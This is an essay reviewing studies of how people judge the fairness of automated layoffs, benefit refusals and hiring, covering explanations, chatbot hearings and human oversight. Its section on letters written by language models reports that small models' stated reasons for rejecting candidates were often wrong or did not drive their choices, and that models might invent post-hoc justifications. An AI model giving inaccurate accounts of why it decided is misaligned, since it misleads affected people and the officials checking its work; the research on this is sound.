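Differences between the human decision-makers probably explain much of the difference between these results. In Corgnet's study, the algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while the human boss could dismiss either one for any reason, including spite. Choi and Chao's manager was settling a quarrel between colleagues, where people readily suspect favouritism. A lecturer who matches students to topics from a list of preferences has little room for spite or favouritism, and in that case it made no difference whether a person or software decided. People may therefore see software as fairer than a person who could be acting on spite or favouritism, but not fairer than one who is applying a rule.

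Corgnet's comparison changes both who decides and how much freedom they have to decide. A third group, in which a human boss had to dismiss the less productive worker, would separate the two effects. If those workers reacted as calmly as the ones the algorithm dismissed, the calmer reactions would be due to the rule rather than the algorithm. This matters for benefit claims, because a caseworker who refuses a claim when the applicant's income is over the limit is already applying a rule. AI may have less of an advantage there than in a layoff where a manager chooses whom to dismiss.

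The experiments also used different questions. Choi and Chao's scale had three items, two of them about bias and impartiality, the qualities people most readily attribute to machines. Newman and colleagues asked whether the process and its outcome were fair, and found that people worried about what software leaves out. The dispatcher could believe that the software was unbiased but had misjudged her, and so answer yes to one question and no to the other.

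Anger may respond differently from trust because it depends on having someone to blame. Consistent with this, the meta-analysis found a clear loss of trust but no clear rise in negative feelings. Some harms also appear only in studies that look for them. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) describes a field experiment that paid about 1,000 gig workers to write slogans for a van-rental company. Workers guided and evaluated by an algorithm were less willing to help colleagues than those managed by a person.

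But the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments on dehumanization found less commitment under AI, while Choi and Chao found more. Choi and Chao's participants knew that they had lost, whereas the university staff in Newman's study, and apparently the participants in the dehumanization experiments, judged a way of making decisions before anyone had lost anything. People may worry in advance about what a machine will miss, and look for someone to blame only after they get bad news. Nobody has tested this directly. Esch and colleagues found evidence against it, since who made the decision mattered no more to students who disliked their presentation topics than to other students, but few students would have seen a disappointing topic as a serious loss.

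People seem less averse to decisions made by software when the consequences are real. Newman's effect fell from 0.50 among strangers reading about "Company X" to 0.11 among employees reading about a policy that might affect them, and there was no effect in Esch's courses. Most of the 53 studies in the meta-analysis used imagined scenarios and only three were field experiments, so its average may overstate how much people object in practice.

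The real consequences in these experiments were also small. Participants lost a few cents, a favourite topic or a few minutes of clicking on dots, and those asked about losing a job outside the laboratory only imagined it. No study here examined a real decision that caused a serious loss, such as a mass layoff or a refusal of benefits. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. With rent to pay, the dispatcher might care much less about who decided than about the loss, as Esch's students did, or might examine the decider far more closely than someone with 50 cents at stake.

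Workers in a mass layoff can also talk to each other, which Dong and colleagues prevented. The dispatcher may accept the ranking on the day because software has no grudges, and then learn from former colleagues that most of the people on the list had taken medical leave. That would work like Choi and Chao's reminder about bias, but with evidence from her own depot. If she takes a week to change her mind, a 40-minute experiment can't detect it.

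## Which explanations help a person who has been turned down?

The dispatcher's letter gave only "restructuring" as the reason. If she hears from former colleagues that most people on the list had taken medical leave, she has something specific to put in her request for a review. The company could have told her on the first day what the ranking counted, while she still had ten days to use the information.

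People who lose a job or a benefit may want an explanation for several purposes. It can justify the decision with a reason they could accept even if they dislike the result. If it includes enough of the evidence, they can check the decision for mistakes. It can show what would change the result, such as supplying a missing document or earning less. It can also show respect, because somebody thought they deserved an account of what happened.

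An explanation can serve some purposes and not others. In Greenberg's pay-cut study, the president justified the cut with charts and showed respect by expressing regret, but the workers had no individual records to check and could do nothing to keep their full pay. Experiments mostly measure how fair an explanation seems, which is better evidence of whether it justifies the decision and shows respect than of whether anyone could use it to find a mistake.

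### One refusal, written four ways

European law requires organizations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions, but does not specify its form. Researchers have settled on a few standard forms, which are easiest to compare when applied to a single case.

Suppose the agency that turned down the warehouse worker scores each claim instead of applying a fixed income limit. Every claim starts at 50 points and needs 60 to be approved. The worker gains 25 points for his medical evidence and 10 for his work history, and loses one point for every $50 of monthly wages. His file shows $2,000 a month, all of it earned by the other man with his name, so he loses 40 points and ends up with 45.

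| Form | What the agency could write | What the claimant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule cited | "Under regulation 14, we consider medical evidence, work history and earnings. Your claim did not meet the standard." | Learn which subjects count, but not which one sank his claim |
| Factors and weights | "Starting score 50, medical evidence +25, work history +10, earnings −40. Total 45. You needed 60." | See that the problem is earnings, and ask why, since he has none |
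| Similar case | "We also refused a man of your age with a back injury, a similar work history and wages of $1,950 a month." | Guess that the agency thinks he earns about as much |
| Smallest change that would reverse the result | "We would have granted your claim if your wages had been $1,250 a month or less." | Work out that the agency has recorded higher wages, and send his payslips |

Researchers usually call the last form a counterfactual explanation. It is the most practical form for a claimant whose file is correct, because someone who really earns $2,000 a month learns exactly how far his income is over the limit. It is much less useful when the deciding factor is something he can't change, such as his age.

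None of the four letters includes the fact the warehouse worker needs most, which is the source of the wages. One more sentence would be enough: "The tax authority's records show that Harlow Foods paid you $2,000 a month from March." He has never worked there, so that sentence would let him spot the error. The standard forms explain how the software got from the file to the result, but they assume the file is correct. Agencies that want people to catch errors like this one also have to show them the evidence.

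### What people make of the different forms

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested the last three of these forms and another that gives statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. Participants judged invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance.

In one online experiment, 325 people each saw 12 cases with one form of explanation or none. The form made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In another, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different form of explanation. Here the form made a clear difference. The explanation that cited a similar case did worst, and it consistently scored lower than the one giving the smallest change that would have led to a different decision.

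Interviews with 19 people suggest that an explanation helps more when it shows the person what they could change. One participant objected that one employee's poor performance did not mean another would perform badly too. The same participant approved of telling a refused borrower that a smaller loan or a higher income would have succeeded, because it left the borrower with alternatives. Another participant thought nobody could do anything with the information that 1.5 percent of women had had their accounts frozen.

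A refused claimant normally gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so the experiment that showed each person a single form is closer to real life. But it had only 65 people per group, so it could have missed modest differences.

Yurrita and co-workers first asked 58 people to compare five explanations of a refused home loan. Forty-three percent preferred an explanation that combined the weight of each factor with the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and no other form got more than 16 percent. The combination was also the most popular choice for helping the applicant contest the decision. People probably want both because the weights show what the bank counted, which an applicant may want to dispute, and the smallest change shows how to meet the bank's existing criteria.

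Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story about Kim, whose loan application a bank's system had rejected. They varied whether Kim got the combined explanation, whether a bank employee oversaw cases in which the system had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the result. The explanation strongly improved ratings of the information Kim received, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The right to contest improved ratings of the procedure, accounting for 14 percent on the same measure. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if it made no difference as if it did.

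Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness about three times as strongly as ratings of the information. A good letter may therefore improve only the smaller part of how people judge fairness, although this is an association and the participants were judging a stranger's loan. Even when Kim, the applicant, had a right to contest the decision, participants rated Kim's voice in the process below the middle of the scale.

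Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposes a broader test of explanations, based on whether they help people contest decisions. Yurrita also wants organizations to explain why they built and introduced the system, as well as how it reached a result. The 21 people whom Yurrita and co-workers interviewed, all of whom had rented out their homes, wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. The Robodebt letters that left out a phone number met none of these needs.

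### A reason about this case

The largest of these experiments suggests that the content of a reason matters more than its form. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official refusal letters: an asylum seeker could not move to a centre near his sister, a mother could not get a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and a student could not enter a master's programme. Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

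Some letters gave no reason, and some said only that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations". Others cited the general criteria. The fullest letters cited the criteria and also gave either the cause of the refusal or a change that would have reversed it. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings, on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason.

| Reason given | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
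|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

When decisions came without a reason, people rated automated ones about 0.6 points less fair than those made by an official. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when people were given a reason specific to the case. The lack of such a reason may also explain why more detail did not help in the experiment by Newman and colleagues, where the extra detail only described the review process in general.

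Overall, telling people the cause of a refusal worked about as well as telling them the smallest change that would have reversed it, which fits Binns and colleagues' finding that the form of explanation matters little to people who see only one. With the daycare letters, though, people thought it fairer to tell the mother that the centres she chose had no free places than to tell her she might have got one if she had considered centres further away. Perhaps the second letter sounded as if the refusal was her fault.

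The most worrying result is that people thought a decision fairer when it came with an empty reason, which told them nothing, than when it came with no reason at all. An agency that wanted only better fairness ratings could raise them somewhat by adding a sentence that helps nobody.

### Explanations after good news and bad news

Moritz tested whether an explanation matters more to people who are rejected. In an experiment reported in the same dissertation as the meta-analysis, 483 people from the German working population applied for an imaginary trainee job and completed 24 short reasoning tasks online. They believed they were being assessed by a human resources manager, an algorithm, or a manager who made the final decision using an algorithm's results. Half learned that they had got through, and the rest that they had not. Some in each group read that the evaluation had considered their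 speed, their accuracy, the number of positions and how they compared with other applicants.

The list of criteria raised trust among rejected applicants by 0.35 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but made no difference to accepted applicants. Accepted applicants trusted an algorithm and manager together more than a manager alone, by 0.47 points, but rejected applicants did not. This may be because accepted applicants enjoy having a person confirm their success, while rejected applicants want to know why they were turned down.

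The evidence for this contrast is not strong. If the outcome did not change the explanation's effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. For the manager's effect, the probability is about one in twenty. Rejected applicants also trusted the algorithm on its own less than they trusted a manager, whereas Choi and Chao's participants thought AI fairer when they lost. But participants in the two studies answered different questions, and Moritz did not find clear evidence that rejection widened the gap in trust.

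The explanation was also untrue, because Moritz had assigned acceptance and rejection at random, regardless of speed and accuracy. Applicants who answered more tasks correctly trusted the process less, whether or not they were accepted. The experiment shows that a plausible list of criteria can restore some of rejected people's trust, but the applicants had no way to tell whether the list was accurate.

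### Letters written by language models

Language models make it easy to write a detailed letter for every refusal. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues for using them, and describes the typical American denial letter as boilerplate that cites obscure criteria and leaves claimants unsure what evidence they lack or how to appeal.

Caputo's sample letter for a disability claim is much more helpful. It explains that the medical evidence did not show that the claimant is unable to do sedentary work, lists the jobs that an expert thinks are still possible, and specifies what evidence an appeal would need. A claimant who disagrees can then respond to those reasons, for example by showing that one of the listed jobs involves lifting, instead of sending another general letter from her doctor. Caputo expects such letters to expose more of the agency's mistakes, to focus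 appeals on the real dispute, and to help people who can't afford a lawyer.

Current models can write a denial letter. Caputo supports this with a study in which models simplified hospital discharge summaries, which already contained the facts. A denial letter must also give the true reason for the decision, so the model needs the case file, the criteria and the findings that led to the refusal. Caputo warns that the model might invent details, and that an agency might use it to write persuasive justifications after the fact to discourage appeals. Human officials can do the same, as Caputo points out, and courts find it hard to catch them.

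The risk that an explanation misstates the reasons for a decision depends on what made the decision. If the agency uses a points score, the language model only has to put the score into words, and anyone with the file can check the explanation against the score. If a language model reads the file and makes the decision itself, the agency may have no record of the reasons except the explanation the model generates when asked, which may not match what drove the decision.

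Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this in a setting that resembles a denial letter. Six small open models answered questions about films and biographies by choosing between candidate answers, each described in a short profile. The models then stated which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked again. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. If the stated reason had mattered, adding the missing fact should often have changed the choice.

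Sometimes the stated reason did matter. One model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death, then switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving the year. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead did not change its choice. The comparison covered 387 such cases, in which three of the models chose among four options. When only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (confidence interval 1.5 to 8.3).

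Rastogi found no reliable effect in the other three models, or in the original three when they had six options. The most robust result was that even the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to a profile the model had not mentioned. The models seem to have reacted partly to where the new text appeared, whatever its content. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile already contained the fact the model described as missing.

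Suppose a letter blames weak medical evidence for a refusal when the real reason was a stranger's wages in the claimant's file. The claimant pays for a specialist's report, waits months for the appointment, and is refused again because the wages are still there. He would find this maddening, and a vague letter would at least not have misdirected him.

Rastogi's error rate comes from small models and film trivia, so it can't show how often a leading model would misstate why it refused a benefit. The related work Rastogi summarizes is also mixed. In one study, models' written reasoning left out a factor that had influenced their answer. Rastogi also notes that researchers disagree about whether people can use a model's explanations to predict what it would do in a slightly different case.

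The method may be more useful to agencies than the numbers. Before sending a letter that gives the claimant's earnings as the reason for refusal, an agency could remove the earnings from a copy of the file and run the system again. If the system still refuses the claim, the letter is wrong or incomplete. An agency can't check a caseworker's explanation this way, because a caseworker can't forget a file and decide it afresh.

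### Explanations that backfire

Binns and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations reduced trust when people thought they lacked detail. Henning and Langenbach's empty reason did not have this effect, perhaps because people expect little from an official letter, so vague explanations shouldn't be relied on to provoke complaints.

Too much detail can also cause problems. Henning and Langenbach cite evidence that long or complicated explanations can reduce trust in automated decisions. In the study of Kim's loan, 70 of the 134 people who saw the explanation praised its detail and 51 wanted to know more about the process or the system, but 23 said that more information could make the explanation harder to follow. One participant in Binns and colleagues' study thought the exact figures showed that the cut-offs were arbitrary, and thought the computer was "mean". A short letter,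 with a fuller file available on request, would probably suit more people than a long letter.

An accurate explanation can also make people angrier. Yurrita and colleagues describe earlier work in which explanations led people to rate the information they received more highly, but also to question how the system used each factor. Such questioning is good if the factor deserves it, though the agency may not welcome it. If the dispatcher's letter had shown that her absences moved her down 12 places in the ranking, she would have had good reason to be furious and something specific to appeal.

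An accurate explanation of a correct decision can still hurt. A worker who really was the slowest at the depot may not want to read each of his scores, and Brockner and colleagues found that bad outcomes damage self-esteem more when the procedure is fair. He still needs to be able to get the scores, but the decision letter doesn't have to open with them.

### Leaving out the AI

Organizations may choose not to mention that they used AI, and many laid-off workers in the Resume Genius survey suspected automation without getting confirmation. Henning and Langenbach found that people rated a refusal less fair when they knew it was automated, so an agency might gain by not disclosing it. That gain is largest for agencies that give no reasons and mostly disappears for those that explain the individual case.

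Moritz warns that concealing the use of an algorithm could damage trust and the organization's reputation, but did not test this. In Esch and colleagues' courses, some lecturers concealed the algorithm without losing students' trust, but the ratings can't show how the students would have reacted if they had found out.

Disclosure also has a practical use that ratings don't measure. If the claimant's letter had said that a computer matched the wage record to him by name, he would have known to ask whose wages they were.

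## Does it count as being heard if a machine listens?

Once the claimant knows that the agency refused him because of another man's wages, he will want to tell somebody. A short-staffed agency may offer him a chatbot. Whether talking to it gives him a voice depends partly on why people value having a voice, which psychologists have tested since the 1970s.

### Speaking without winning

*Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) reviews the early research and describes two kinds of control. Decision control is a say in the result itself, as when two sides bargain. Process control is a say in what evidence and arguments the decider hears. A claimant has almost no decision control, and his process control depends on how the agency designs the conversation. A chatbot that lets him tell his story in his own order gives him more process control than one that offers four answers to choose from. Michigan's fraud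 questionnaire also limited people to set answers.

In a 1977 experiment, Folger tested whether voice matters apart from the outcome. Participants earned money, which a manager divided unfairly to their disadvantage. Some could say what they thought a fair division would be, but Folger controlled the payments, so speaking could not increase their pay. They still felt less unfairly treated than participants who could not speak. They may have hoped that speaking would help, so the finding does not rule out self-interest.

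In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value giving their opinion even when it can't change the decision. They had 179 undergraduates work towards a goal that the experimenter set. One group gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, a second gave it afterwards, when it could no longer affect the goal, and a third gave none. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. People seem to value being listened to as well as the chance to influence a decision, which fits the idea that they care about their standing with whoever decides.

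Both motives also appeared in Menke's own experiment, in which 104 students reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. They thought the procedure was fairer when their comments were more likely to affect the result, and also when the appraiser was more considerate. The groups did not detectably differ in what they wrote. An agency may therefore be unable to tell from claimants' messages whether the claimants expect anyone to act on them.

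The stakes were small, and a student allowed to comment on a goal that is already fixed has lost very little. Folger later suggested that people can judge a procedure by the result it typically produces. On that view, claimants should stop valuing a hearing once they learn that it has never reversed a refusal.

### When nobody takes any notice

Voice can also make things worse. In 1979, Folger and three co-workers found that voice usually made people more satisfied with poor pay, but the benefit disappeared when they learned that someone else also thought the pay unfair. Those who had spoken could then be more resentful than those who had not, which psychologists call the frustration effect. A plausible reason is that hearing someone agree leads people to think their argument was good and the decider had no excuse for ignoring it.

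People's suspicions about the decider's motives matter too. In a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare institution, those with more opportunity to influence decisions spoke up more, but the link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded what they said. A single survey cannot show which came first. This one suggests that being asked helps less when people feel ignored, but not that it does outright harm, which Lind and Tyler thought was rare.

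AI could easily create the conditions for the frustration effect. A claimant who spends twenty minutes explaining himself and is refused five seconds later may conclude that nothing he said was considered, even if the software did take it into account. Laid-off workers can also compare transcripts. Suppose the dispatcher and six former colleagues all told the company's chatbot about their medical leave and received the same paragraph in reply. Each would know that the others shared the grievance and that the company had ignored them all.

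### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether a hearing makes a decision seem fairer when an algorithm is the judge. American adults read about a man who sought bail, a refund for a camera, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always lost. The cases varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was something anyone could follow or nobody could put in simple terms.

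In the algorithm's version of the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Participants read that this let the algorithm evaluate his "credibility and emotions", then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, a hearing raised the average rating by 0.30 points, and having an algorithm decide lowered it by 0.47. The hearing seemed to raise ratings more for a human judge than for an algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Chen and colleagues ran the bail case again with 5,086 people. These are the averages their model gives.

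| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing | Gain from the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 0.36 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 0.23 |

The difference between the two gains was again small enough to be due to chance. So participants did value a hearing before an algorithm, but the algorithm that heard John still scored about 0.3 points below the human judge who didn't hear him.

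Reasoning that anyone could follow raised ratings by about another 0.3 points. If the average effects are added together, an algorithm that held a hearing and gave reasoning people could follow would score about 4.4, roughly the same as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It is most relevant to agencies that now give people neither a hearing nor a clear reason, as happens in many benefit refusals.

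Participants' beliefs about the judge's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of their preference for the human than their beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak or whether the judge understood him. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a claimant might mind a machine less if he had good evidence that it got cases right.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how a hearing feels to the person speaking, because participants did not speak to a computer or lose anything. The text also assured them that the algorithm was highly accurate and could take in what John said, which a real claimant would have to work out from its replies. Chen and colleagues ran the experiments in 2020 and 2021, so, like Newman's, they predate the widespread use of chatbots. Familiarity with chatbots could since have raised or lowered the ratings people would give.

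### Feeling understood by software

In a later study, Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), participants described a difficult situation they were dealing with, and either an AI system or an untrained person replied. The researchers told some participants the truth about who had replied and misled others, so they could separate the effect of the reply's words from the effect of being told who wrote it.

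People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, an announcement by the researchers' university, reports that the two effects roughly cancelled out. As a result, people who got an honestly labelled reply felt about equally heard by the AI and by the person, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The AI label lowered this feeling by less among people who already liked AI.

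The AI's replies may have done well partly because they offered support without overwhelming people with practical suggestions. That suits someone upset about a quarrel, but it would serve the claimant badly because he needs to know which document to send and by when. A chatbot that an agency tuned to make people feel heard might give him a sympathetic answer that omits the address he needs.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether a person or an AI would respond to them, and always knew which it was. In the first, 152 people imagined twenty painful events, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each event, they picked a card from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". Undergraduate research assistants had written the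 human replies, and ChatGPT had written the AI replies. In a later study, some of the human replies came from trained crisis responders, and the last study asked people about events in their own lives.

People chose the human more often, but they rated the AI's replies higher for quality, for making them feel heard, and even for effort. These ratings may somewhat overstate the AI's advantage, because people rated only the replies they had chosen, and those who often picked the AI deck probably liked AI to begin with. The preference for a human still matters to an agency that claimants can reach only through a chatbot, because they might rate the chatbot well afterwards and still have wanted a person.

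Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that other findings on AI and social support conflict. In some studies people found social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate, while in others they responded to it in meaningful ways.

In a 2025 working paper, Li and Shih studied something closer to the anger that people bring to an appeal or an exit interview. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes how more than 1,200 participants each wrote at least 80 words about something at work that had made them angry, rated their anger from 1 to 7, and then discussed it online with a bot. Some believed that they were talking to Emily Carter, a human expert in managing emotions, whose photograph appeared on the screen. In half of the versions, the bot began by acknowledging the person's feelings, for instance by saying it could see why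 the incident was so troubling. In the others, it kept to the facts.

| What participants believed | Average fall in anger, bot acknowledged feelings | Average fall in anger, bot kept to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to a human expert | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| They were talking to an AI | 1.18 | 0.92 |

Acknowledging feelings helped by about a quarter of a point whether the bot was labeled human or AI, and the human label helped by about a third of a point. The bot labeled as AI that acknowledged feelings did nearly as well as the supposed human expert who did not. Since all participants wrote about the incident and then talked about it, the comparison can't show how much of their anger would have faded anyway. It also can't show how a real expert would have done, because the supposed expert, Emily Carter, was also a bot.

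People were calmer after talking to Li and Shih's bot, though it couldn't change what their managers had done to them. The replies in the experiments by Yin and Wenger and their co-workers also changed nothing outside the conversation. These studies are good evidence that software can make people feel understood, but they don't test voice, because nobody in them was talking to whoever makes the decision.

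### What happens to a fact

Being understood, having a fact recorded and changing a decision are separate benefits. An AI intake interview (a conversation that collects a person's account for the file) provides some of them better than others.

A machine can make people feel understood, though somewhat less so because it is a machine. It can probably record facts better than a paper form, because it can ask follow-up questions, work at any hour and read back what it has noted. However good the conversation is, the machine can change a decision only if the organization connects it to a person or system with the authority to do so.

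Suppose the agency had noticed the odd wages on the warehouse worker's file before refusing him. It wrote to ask for his payslips by 3 March. He went into hospital with an infection on 26 February and came home on 9 March. On 4 March the agency's software closed his claim because he had not replied. The next week he told the agency's chatbot that he missed the letter because he was in hospital.

A chatbot might tell a man whose claim was closed that this must have been a frightening time and that it understands his frustration. The reply may well make him feel better, but it doesn't reopen his claim.

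For his message to count as evidence, the chatbot has to recognise that the hospital stay bears on the deadline. It should ask when he went in and when he came out, then show him the note it will record: "In hospital from 26 February to 9 March. Deadline for payslips was 3 March. Asks the agency to accept them late." The dates are the important part, and a careless summary could omit them and reduce the message to "claimant reports health problems", which the agency already knew because he is claiming for a spinal injury. Anyone who read only that summary would have no reason to reopen the claim. He needs to be able to see the note and correct it, because otherwise he would have no way to know what they had read.

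The agency also needs a rule under which the note can affect the decision. If its regulations allow late evidence for a good reason, the software must be able to record that reason and send the request to an officer or program that can apply the rule. If the only outcomes are "replied in time" and "did not reply", the software cannot take the hospital stay into account. Robodebt staff had a similar problem with evidence already on file.

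Next, the agency may want proof. It could ask him for a discharge letter or, with his permission, ask the hospital directly, which would save him work when he has just come home. Then it has to reopen the claim, accept the payslips and check the wage record again. If it only accepted his excuse, the stranger's wages would stay on his file.

Finally, the reply should deal with what he said. "We accept that you were in hospital on 3 March and have reopened your claim" would do this, and so could a refusal. If he had been in hospital for two days in January, the agency could reasonably answer that this did not stop him replying in March. Voice doesn't entitle him to win, but his reason has to be capable of changing the result, and the reply should explain why it did or didn't.

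The agency can test whether a claimant's explanation affects the decision by moving the hospital stay to January in a copy of the file and running the case again. The same check can expose a false reason in a denial letter. The agency can also count how often claims were reopened after the chatbot recorded a good reason for lateness. If that never happened in several thousand conversations, the chatbot has been collecting explanations without any effect on the claims, and the frustration effect predicts that claimants will react badly when they find out.

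The chatbot might have been most useful before the deadline passed. On 1 March no officer would have taken a call from his hospital ward at eleven at night, but if the chatbot could extend deadlines, he could have typed one sentence from his bed and the agency would not have closed his claim.

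## When does a person have to decide, check or deliver the decision?

An agency risks little by letting a chatbot extend a deadline, but letting software refuse a claim or select a worker for layoff is more serious, and many people would want a person involved. That person could make the decision, check the software's recommendation, or tell the affected person the outcome. The dispatcher's company had people in all three roles, yet nobody noticed her medical leave until she pointed it out.

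### Who decides

Most experiments on this question change who decides but keep the quality of the decisions the same, so they can't show whether people want a human decision-maker for its own sake or because they expect fewer mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied both. They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States, three quarters of whom said AI had evaluated them before. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

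This was a conjoint experiment, which describes every option by the same list of features and sets each feature at random so that researchers can separate the effect of one feature from the rest. The features were who decides, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects (10, 20 or 30 percent), and whether it offers an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection, or an independent audit for bias. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

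| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| A person decides among the applicants AI lets through, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 points |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request (opt-out) | +12.9 points |
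| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

Together, the two kinds of human involvement were worth 27.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from the value of cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, as Thibaut and Walker's account implies. If so, an appeal should be worth more in a system that makes more mistakes, but its value changed by only 0.1 points between a 10 percent and a 30 percent error rate. To check that they had not missed a difference, the researchers decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points as negligible. The plausible range for the change in an appeal's value was −2.0 to +2.2 points, within that limit. The ranges for the opt-out, the audit and the explanation were also within it.

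The value of human involvement fell by 4.6 points as errors rose, whereas the error-correction explanation predicts a rise. However, the drop appeared only at the highest error rate and was not significant in a second statistical model.

The steady value of an appeal fits the idea that people want procedures that recognize their standing. Wang and colleagues mention two other possible explanations. People may doubt that an appeal will work in a company that makes so many mistakes, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system performs better than its stated error rate suggests. The descriptions did not include how often appeals succeeded.

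When AI screens applicants first, no person sees the ones it rejects, so the software alone decides their cases. The table shows that people liked this arrangement only 3 points less than one in which a person decides on every applicant, and the gap did not grow with the error rate. An employer could therefore truthfully advertise that "a human decides" and win most of the approval, even though software alone rejected everyone who failed the first screen.

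### Two systems compared

Suppose an employer is choosing between two systems, neither of which offers an explanation, an opt-out or an audit. In system A, the AI decides alone and wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. In system B, a person decides after seeing the AI's suggestions, and the result is wrong for 30 percent. Adding up the average effects of each system's features gives a rough estimate of how attractive it would be.

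| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected, per 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Points for who decides | 0 | 28.7 |
| Points for accuracy | 28.5 | 0 |
| Total | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| Total if system A adds an appeal | 44.1 | 28.7 |

Job seekers would be about equally likely to choose either system, although B turns away 200 more qualified people in every thousand. Many more would choose A than B if A allowed appeals. An employer with accurate software might do best to have its staff re-review rejections, provided the reviewers can change the result.

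The sums are approximate, and Wang and colleagues warn that the effects aren't exchange rates. Each effect is an average across people with strong and weak preferences, so it doesn't show that any particular job seeker would accept 20 points more error in return for a human decision. Afterwards, the 200 extra people whom system B rejects might well wish the software had decided instead.

The study has other limits. The choices were hypothetical, people couldn't refuse both systems, and appealing took no time or effort. Respondents came from an online panel that doesn't represent all job seekers. Most importantly, the study covered only hiring. Unlike a rejected job applicant, the claimant can't apply elsewhere, which might make him care more about accuracy, about having a person decide, or both.

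The result also seems to conflict with the experiment on Kim's loan, where human oversight had no detectable effect on fairness ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the bank employee only supervised the system, while the person in the hiring study made the decision. Likewise, rejected applicants in Moritz's experiment trusted an algorithm and a manager together no more than a manager alone. People who want a person to decide may not be satisfied if that person only approves the system's decision.

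### Who checks

Many organizations nevertheless have a person sign off on the software's decision, because this is cheaper. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes human oversight as central to efforts around the world to regulate these algorithms. Oversight protects people only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong.

Human reviewers often don't correct errors in AI outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

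Expertise reduces deference to wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the images throughout, while a caseworker with only a score and a wage record has much less evidence to check a decision against.

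The same paper cites a study in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had. A second caseworker who reads a colleague's conclusion before opening the file may therefore be misled much as they would be by an AI's conclusion.

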